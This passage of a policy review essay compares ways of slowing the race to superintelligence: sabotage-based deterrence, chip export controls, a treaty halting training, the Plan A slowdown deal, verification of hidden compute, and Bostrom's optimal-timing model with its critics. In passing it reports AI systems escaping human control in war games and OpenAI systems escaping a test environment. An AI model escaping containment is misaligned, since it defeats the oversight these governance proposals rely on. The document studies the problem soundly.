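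In this model, a country that pauses gives up only speed. It can still win, and if it does, its AI is perfectly safe. In reality, a country that pauses might lose any chance of winning, and its AI might still be unsafe, so the model probably makes pausing look more attractive than it would be.

A government also acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ greatly from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, an international declaration and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These are better evidence of public worry than of governments' willingness to stop, since a government can pay for safety tests while racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would share human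 aims. Even Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a pause currently seems limited.

Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check the algebra, so the affiliation is more relevant to the choice of assumptions and the optimistic reading of recent trends.

### Deterrence by sabotage

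A government that doesn't fear superintelligence may still fear what a rival would do to stop its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeds.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Sabotage, by contrast, comes before the feared event and can stop a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. A government would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds tampering with a rival's models and attacking its chip supply, and cites precedents such as Allied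 sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons project and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are realistic. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology, so they could begin without a new treaty.

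The clearest trigger for sabotage would be recursive self-improvement with no human involvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". A government that expected an attack at that point might avoid full automation and choose slower methods. If it went ahead anyway, it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, unlike an arms race, which speeds them up. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence can delay superintelligence for some years, until states can check on one another more reliably.

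### Whether threats of sabotage would be stable

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may give a rival no reason to stop. A country loses its project whether it abandons it or somebody sabotages it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant country would face increasingly severe measures. But the most severe measure is a military strike, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then a strike might be too late, and it would be very dangerous.

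Deterrence also requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that this will be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether the programs inside have started to improve themselves. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested that such self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months or years.

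This is the same difficulty as the hidden delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the consequences are far worse. A company that learns too late of a rival's progress loses customers, whereas a government that fears learning too late may attack a project that posed no threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could make the situation dangerously unstable, because if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation, and Carlsmith mentions that countries could deliberately build data centres that are easy to attack. But weak security also makes theft easier. Anthropic delayed a training run in November partly to improve its security. That is sensible for a company that worries about theft,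 but it also removes one of the milder ways a foreign government could stop the company.

Some critics doubt that either side has enough reason to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This resembles the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If Erdil is right that self-improvement soon runs short of chips and data, governments have less to fear from a rival's automated laboratory and less reason to sabotage it.

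As Katzke and Futerman warned, fear of a decisive advantage can also start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that foreign governments might be tempted to attack first if they thought the United States would use such an advantage to destroy them.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. That is a fair reply to critics who assume there would otherwise be peace. The clearer warnings, regular talks and inspections they propose would probably reduce the chance of a mistaken attack, but these measures require rivals to cooperate. Without them, threats may slow AI development, but with a considerable risk of war.

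### Export controls

A country can also slow a rival by refusing to sell it chips. The United States has done this to China for several years, though it has often changed its policy. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and then reversed the decision within about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

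Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet three people told The Information that Kessler had also pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to win a race.

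In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported a new rule on November 16 that restricts sales to overseas data centres and requires licences for five more countries. The announcement came as Trump prepared for talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

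Companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. The firm also estimates that restricted chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, enough for at least one very large data centre.

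Export controls don't directly slow the frontier, because American companies are ahead. They may even speed it up, because while chips are scarce, a processor that a Chinese company can't buy or rent is available to someone else, possibly an American developer. The controls also encourage China to build up its own chip supply, and SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China. If China eventually made enough good chips, the United States could no longer use export controls to slow Chinese AI development.

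The controls could still help indirectly by lengthening the American lead, which would give American companies more time to slow down for safety. But a country that is falling behind may become more eager to race, and Roussel and colleagues' model shows both effects. When the countries are level and the winner takes everything, neither will pause against a racing rival unless *C* is above 8.9. If one country has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 advantage in speed that a racing country has over a pausing one, it will pause on its own if *C* is above about 1.4. But the country behind will then join a pause only if *C* is above 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level.

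Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races. The country behind overtakes the leader about 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is roughly 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A longer lead could therefore make the world safer even though it makes the country behind more reckless. But this depends on the leader pausing, and the November rule does not require American companies to slow down.

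## What an agreement to slow down assumes, and how it compares with slowing through rivalry

Threats and export controls act on a rival, whereas an agreement also binds the country that is ahead and requires each government to let its main competitor inspect its data centres. Two groups have proposed such agreements in enough detail for critics to look for weak points. One proposal would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The other would let development continue, but slowly enough to delay superintelligence by ten years.

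### A treaty that halts development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty of fifteen articles. They think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first hold the only two seats on its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

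The draft's central rule limits how much calculation can go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
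| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move it to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also ban research that would make general AI cheaper to train or let developers spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

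Penalties would begin with trade sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. They would apply to countries that never signed as well as to members. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and suggest starting with hotlines and voluntary disclosure.

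### A deal that slows development

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario usually known as Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team offers this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Larsen, a team member, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

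Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, describes the terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, then move almost all of them to sites that the other side's auditors can enter. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and put systems of that level to work on alignment.

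Kokotajlo explained the principles behind the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under it, nobody lets AI systems improve themselves rapidly, developers publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries get the chance to catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing, either through kill switches or because the new data centres are in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

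Scher and colleagues would freeze both the size of training runs and the methods, whereas Plan A lets the number of chips grow and tries to hold back the methods.

### Who has to believe in the danger

According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government feared superintelligence enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. A year later, Kokotajlo thought China's leaders probably still didn't take loss of control seriously and expected to win in the long run. He accepts that they have no reason to sign an agreement while they hold these views.

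He also argues that a government that doesn't fear loss of control could still want a deal because it fears falling behind or a war. Whether this works depends on the government's chance of winning. In the earlier example of two rival countries, each values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.4 and a shared order at 0.7. A government that sees no danger and gives itself a 20% chance of winning expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52, from a race, so it would prefer the shared order. Its rival, with an 80% chance, expects 0.88, so it would sign only if it saw more than about a 20% chance that racing would end in extinction and thought the deal would remove that risk.

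So the beliefs of the leading country, currently the United States, matter most. Kokotajlo also leans towards thinking the Americans would be harder to persuade, although he considers them more likely to take loss of control seriously.

A critic of Plan A doubts that China would sign either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, solar panels and industrial robots. A rising power may not accept extremely intrusive inspections to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, but that is true only if the Americans notice. If each government put its own chance of winning at 60%, both would expect a payoff of 0.76 from a race and neither would sign.

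Governments can change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration rejected licensing AI and later stopped the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it feared that users could get round the model's safeguards. In a good number of the about 100 war games his team has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, but usually after an AI system had escaped human control. War games show what the players think leaders would do, which is weak evidence about real leaders. But if the players are right, governments may come to believe in the danger too late for a deal that takes a year or two to set up.

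Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that the scenario assumes American politicians will treat AI and China as a single issue by 2028. A president who feared the AI companies might instead nationalise them, which would be easier to explain to voters than a partnership with China. Nationalisation could speed up or slow down AI development, depending on what the president wanted.

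### A small number of suppliers

Both plans depend on chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip. China is developing its own suppliers, but as a party to the agreement it would have to open their factories to inspectors too.

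Chips already in use are harder to account for, especially those smuggled into China. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they are. It might then be unable to prove that it had no secret project, even if it wanted a deal and acted honestly. He wants the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them. If he is right, half-enforced controls may lengthen the American lead now but make a later agreement harder to verify, a drawback their supporters seldom consider.

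A pause by the United States and China alone would also not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They therefore propose pressing every other country to join. Plan A brings in most major countries over a year or two.

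If an agreement restricts research, enforcing it also depends on how many people can do that research. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Governments could interview that many people and keep track of where they work. But roughly 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

### Whether inspectors would notice cheating

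Inspectors would have two jobs: to check what the declared data centres are doing, and to find any that nobody has declared.

With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did. Connecting the chips in a declared data centre with slow cables would therefore let a company serve its customers but not train anything large. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched.

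Plan A estimates that the monitoring devices could be ready in one to two years, at an initial cost of several billion dollars, and would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-proof controls inside the chips to take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures, which could shorten the wait.

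Telling training apart from ordinary use may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. They warned that once such systems existed, an agreement would have to control what people used them for, which would require far more intrusive checks. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that such systems now exist. Slow cables would not stop them from doing forbidden research, so a treaty signed now would need some other way to do so.

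Scher and colleagues think nobody could easily hide an undeclared data centre with 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. On their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 could do so in four months. A country could therefore break the main rule at a site that its rivals might well miss.

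This is less alarming than it sounds because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same 1,000 chips for more than three years. The hidden site would become a serious threat only if better methods let it do much more with those chips.

Under the treaty, a country that suspected another could request a surprise inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China or the United States could block inspections of its own sites. A refusal would raise suspicion without revealing what was in the building. The treaty therefore also relies on national intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom other members would offer asylum.

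Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also warns that if production of ordinary consumer hardware grew fast enough, one buyer might collect a dangerous quantity without anyone noticing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan is to cap sales, or redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, if production looks likely to reach about twice today's level.

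Monitoring on this scale threatens privacy. Plan A would give governments physical access to most of the data passing through the chips so that they could see what the chips are doing. The plan's critic points out that if nearly all work depends on AI, governments would have access to nearly everything people do. The plan exempts services that keep no record of what users ask, but it reserves only a small share of computing power for them and has no mechanism to make governments respect the exemption. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under the other options the team had considered, except possibly shutting down AI development. Even so, neither government would lose much by dropping the exemption during negotiations, since the people it protects would not be taking part.

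### How better algorithms undo limits on compute

A limit on compute holds back capability only as long as developers need that much compute. The 2024 estimate from Epoch AI was that better methods halve the requirement about every eight months. If a leader pauses and a smaller actor carries on, the time the smaller one needs to reach the leader's level is

months to catch up = halving time × log₂(1 ÷ its share of the leader's compute)

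where log₂ gives the number of halvings needed. An actor with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings, and one with a hundredth needs about 6.6. The table also covers both ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

| Share of the leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1.5% | 30 months | 48 months | 85 months |
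| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Having a hundredth of the compute instead of a tenth only doubles the delay. An agreement that covers 99% of the world's chips might therefore hold for between three and eight years, if nothing slowed the improvement in methods. That is long enough to be useful but well short of the decades that Scher and colleagues want. Better methods would also make their thresholds less effective. If efficiency tripled each year, as they assume, a run small enough to need no permission would match today's forbidden runs after just over four years.

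A single invention might reduce the compute needed without the warning that steady progress gives. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The eight-month figure comes from models built before AI did much of the research. If METR is right about the acceleration at Anthropic, a developer whose AI systems are good at research may now be closer to the five-month column. The smaller actor might also get more chips. If it doubled its stock every year, the 27 months would shrink to 16 and the 53 to 32, which is why both plans track new chips as well as existing ones.

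On the other hand, a pause would probably slow the search for better methods. Many methods can be shown to work only in large experiments, which the leaders would have stopped running and the smaller actor would not have the compute to run. The smaller actor would also have fewer researchers and fewer new ideas to copy from the leaders. A reader who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that were right, and a pause stopped all of that progress, the halving time would rise from 8 months to 80, and an actor with a tenth of the compute would need 22 years. This is close to a best case, because no pause would stop all large experiments and some ideas work at any scale.

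*Plan A* expects a hidden Chinese project with 1.5% of the country's chips to need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. The table gives it only four years at the usual halving time, assuming it had 1.5% of the leader's compute. Part of the difference is that the project would have to go well beyond the level at which the leaders had agreed to stop. If it only had to match that level, it would take ten years only with a halving time of about 20 months. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

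Another reader thought the plan far too relaxed about this, because if researchers can still share ideas freely, somebody may publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then achieve little. Kokotajlo's team replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, by steering developers towards improving models with more chips, which inspectors can count and governments can destroy.

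One person who worked on the scenario prefers almost the opposite approach, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on methods continue at the slower pace that scarce chips would allow. This person thinks the restriction would, by itself, gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would require less policing of ideas than the treaty, but AI companies and their customers would lose far more than under Plan A.

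### Approving the next step without giving away secrets

Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Such a limit can stop development without anyone having to judge a particular model. Allowing development to continue is harder, because somebody has to decide that the next model is safe. That requires knowing how its developer plans to build it, which is information a rival government would also want.

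Under the treaty, inspectors could read all the code and data for a medium-sized training run, but only under supervision and without taking copies. They would still remember what they had read. This matters less during the halt, because the approved list contains only known methods and inventing better ones is illegal. Secrets would become valuable again as soon as the members wanted to resume AI development.

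Plan A would end most secrecy by having developers publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, though not the finished models or their customers' conversations. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the attraction in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, adds that openness makes it easier to write precise safety rules.

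American companies would lose a lot from this, since they would give up methods that help keep them ahead. A hidden project would also benefit, because it could copy each published improvement and use all its chips for training, which would bring it closer to the catch-up times in the table.

The reader who worried about published methods suggested instead that only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories. Somebody else objected that if those officials learned of a very efficient method, both governments would have it, and each could use it in secret. Publishing the method would let even more people use it, but everyone would know that it existed and could tighten the limits. The choice between secrecy and publication depends partly on whether one is more afraid of the two governments or of everybody else.

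Plan A also lacks a procedure for settling disagreements, which is its critic's main complaint. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

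The critic says this is the kind of contest of strength that agreements are supposed to replace. No government would let a rival hold a kill switch over its economy without knowing how the two would settle disputes before anyone used it. One author answered that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that openness followed by hard bargaining would still be better than the present situation. Even if that is so, it gives a government little reason to sign.

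Under the treaty's rule, inspectors from either country can refuse a training run. This protects against a reckless partner, but it also lets the country that is behind block a safe step for as long as it likes, or demand something in exchange for approval. Within one country, a neutral licensing body of the kind Carlsmith favours could avoid this problem, but two superpowers would first have to agree on who was neutral.

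### Lasting longer than one government

Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents for an AI agreement. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before a new American president, Donald Trump, withdrew from it. A ten-year AI agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

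The AI treaty's terms for leaving are strict, but they rely on the cooperation of the country that is leaving. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and put up with the sanctions. If a member left the AI treaty and kept its chips, the others would have to choose between accepting this and attacking its data centres.

The longer an agreement lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would also become. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about ten times as large after two and a half years and about a hundred times as large after five. Rivals would resume the race with all those chips and little time to react. To reduce this danger, the treaty would cap chip production, while Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy.

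The critic doubts that mutual destruction of chips would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but no instrument can detect that an AI system is about to escape control, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Governments might also destroy each other's chips for reasons unrelated to loss of control. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could come out ahead if both lost their data centres, and either might fear that an unstable leader on the other side would order the chips destroyed. The objection is strong, because a government that signed would be exchanging a vague danger for a very specific one.

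Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them somewhat even if China refused. This approach also avoids negotiating with a rival at the start. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and American voters might not tolerate it for long if China was visibly catching up.

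### Agreement and rivalry compared

Neither plan fully replaces rivalry. The treaty authorises sabotage as a last resort, and Plan A builds the means of sabotage into the data centres. Compared with a threat alone, an agreement adds inspections, which make a mistaken attack less likely, and sets out in advance what would provoke an attack.

Some parts of an agreement could also help without the rest. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that fear a shared disaster can keep a slow pace more easily if they see each other's progress quickly. Publishing research and registering chips would let rivals do this even without a treaty. These measures commit a government to very little, so they are probably the easiest place to start.

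| | Agreement | Fear of a shared disaster | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Little trust in the rival's word, but confidence in the inspections and that the rival won't misuse its access | An expectation that the rival will hold back if you do, unless the danger is so great that holding back pays anyway | None in the rival's aims, but some confidence that it won't attack without cause |
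| **Shared belief** | Both governments must prefer the deal to a race, and the leader probably has to fear loss of control | Each side must think that racing could ruin it too | Each side must fear what the other would do with superintelligence, but need not fear loss of control |
| **Verification** | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres and checks on research | A fairly prompt view of the rival's progress | Spying good enough to spot dangerous progress in time |
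| **How long it might last** | About ten years under Plan A and possibly decades under the treaty, but perhaps only three to eight if 1% of chips stay hidden and methods keep improving | As long as the danger looks large beside the profits from going faster | Some years, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right |
| **What breaks it** | A hidden project, a much better algorithm, a dispute over the next step or a government that withdraws | A rival that doubts the danger, hidden progress or very fast growth in profits | Late detection, data centres too secure to sabotage quietly or an attack made in error |

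## How slowly a prudent world would choose to go

An agreement can settle who slows down and how others verify it, but someone still has to decide how much to slow down. Carlsmith expects that a wise world would hold back superintelligence for several years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, now argues that the best delay may be only months or a few years, and that it may even be best to hurry before slowing down. If he is right, a wiser world would not necessarily develop AI much more slowly.

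### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure ageing, or it might kill everyone. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a large risk in surgery. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

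Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, mainly how long they live. He assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom has told a critic that he did not mean this first calculation to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

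His main model adds the option of waiting. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, so a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth is 18% a year later. Each year, 2.5% of people die of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays below, and the last column is calculated from its formulas.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Risk at launch after the best delay |
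|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

A prudent world would delay longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is extremely high. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay removes most of the danger. If it improves very slowly, people die while they wait and the delay adds little safety.

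### When another year is worth waiting for

The core of the model is a simple rule. Another year's delay is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly cost of waiting

The cost is mainly the chance of dying of something else before the launch. Bostrom's exact version also allows for the fact that some of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway. The risk at which it becomes best to stop waiting is

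risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (0.025), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007) and *r* is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls (about 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). The starting risk does not appear in the formula. If risk falls by a tenth each year, a world that starts at 80% and a world that starts at 20% should both launch when it reaches 19%, though the first will take much longer to get there.

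How long to delay superintelligence therefore depends more on how quickly safety research reduces the risk than on how high the risk is at the start. In the table, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies no delay, while a 5% risk that halves every year justifies a delay of seven months. The exception is a risk so high and so hard to reduce that it is best never to launch.

The result also depends heavily on the death rate, and Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, as if a child were as likely to die next year as a grandparent. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but over several decades the people now alive would grow old and their death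 rate would rise well above 0.75%.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting that year roughly breaks even, and the best delay is eight months. At Carlsmith's, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to 7.5%, which takes about nine years. Correcting the death rate therefore lengthens the best delay from eight months to close to the ten years that Plan A proposes.

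### Hurrying first and pausing late

Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the wait into two phases. The first lasts until somebody has a system that could be launched as full AGI, and the second is a deliberate pause before launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months of the pause, then at 25% a year for about a year, at 5% or 10% for several years, and at 2% after that.

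If the risk is 20% when the system is ready and the fastest period of progress lasts four months, the risk drops to about 13% in those four months and to 10% over the following year. If progress then slows to removing 5% of the remaining risk per year, another year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. That is less than the loss from deaths during that year at either Bostrom's or Carlsmith's death rate, so the best pause is about 16 months.

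In many of these scenarios it is also best to speed up the arrival of the first system, because people keep dying during the first phase while safety improves only moderately. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that pausing too early might look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept a later pause.

This argument seriously challenges the assumption that prudence means slowing down now. But it relies on developers being able to stop when they are most tempted to continue, just after they have built an extremely valuable system and while their rivals are a few months behind. Bostrom accepts that a leader may have little time to spare. Getting there faster could make pausing harder, because inspectors and governments would have less time to prepare.

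The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, although systems built by OpenAI have already escaped from a test environment. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, some of the waiting has to happen before anyone builds them.

### Counting future generations

Unlike an operation, which endangers only the patient, extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves those people out, which Carlsmith calls a glaring moral omission. Carlsmith suggests a parallel calculation for humanity as a whole, in which the risk of waiting is that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization first. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

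The table applies the simple rule to a starting risk of 20%, using Carlsmith's two figures.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if only deaths among the living count (0.75% a year) | Delay if only humanity's survival counts (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 69 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 7 years |

The longest delays are not realistic, because researchers solve the easiest problems first and safety would probably not improve at a steady rate for decades. Carlsmith concludes only that a delay of at least a few years is likely to be worthwhile, and possibly quite a bit longer. His biggest doubt is whether the world would stay as safe as it is now during the delay. If AI made engineered pandemics much easier and the chance of some other catastrophe rose to 1% a year, the 28-year delay would shrink to about seven years. If AI tools that fall short of superintelligence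 made the world safer instead, waiting would be less risky.

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the delay Bostrom calculates. One reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formulas and death rate then give a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 6%.

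In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, criticises the paper for leaving out future people and for replacing what people want with what would maximise their years of healthy life. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

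Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to evade objections. Häggström argues that readers will remember the surgery comparison and the case for speed, but if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

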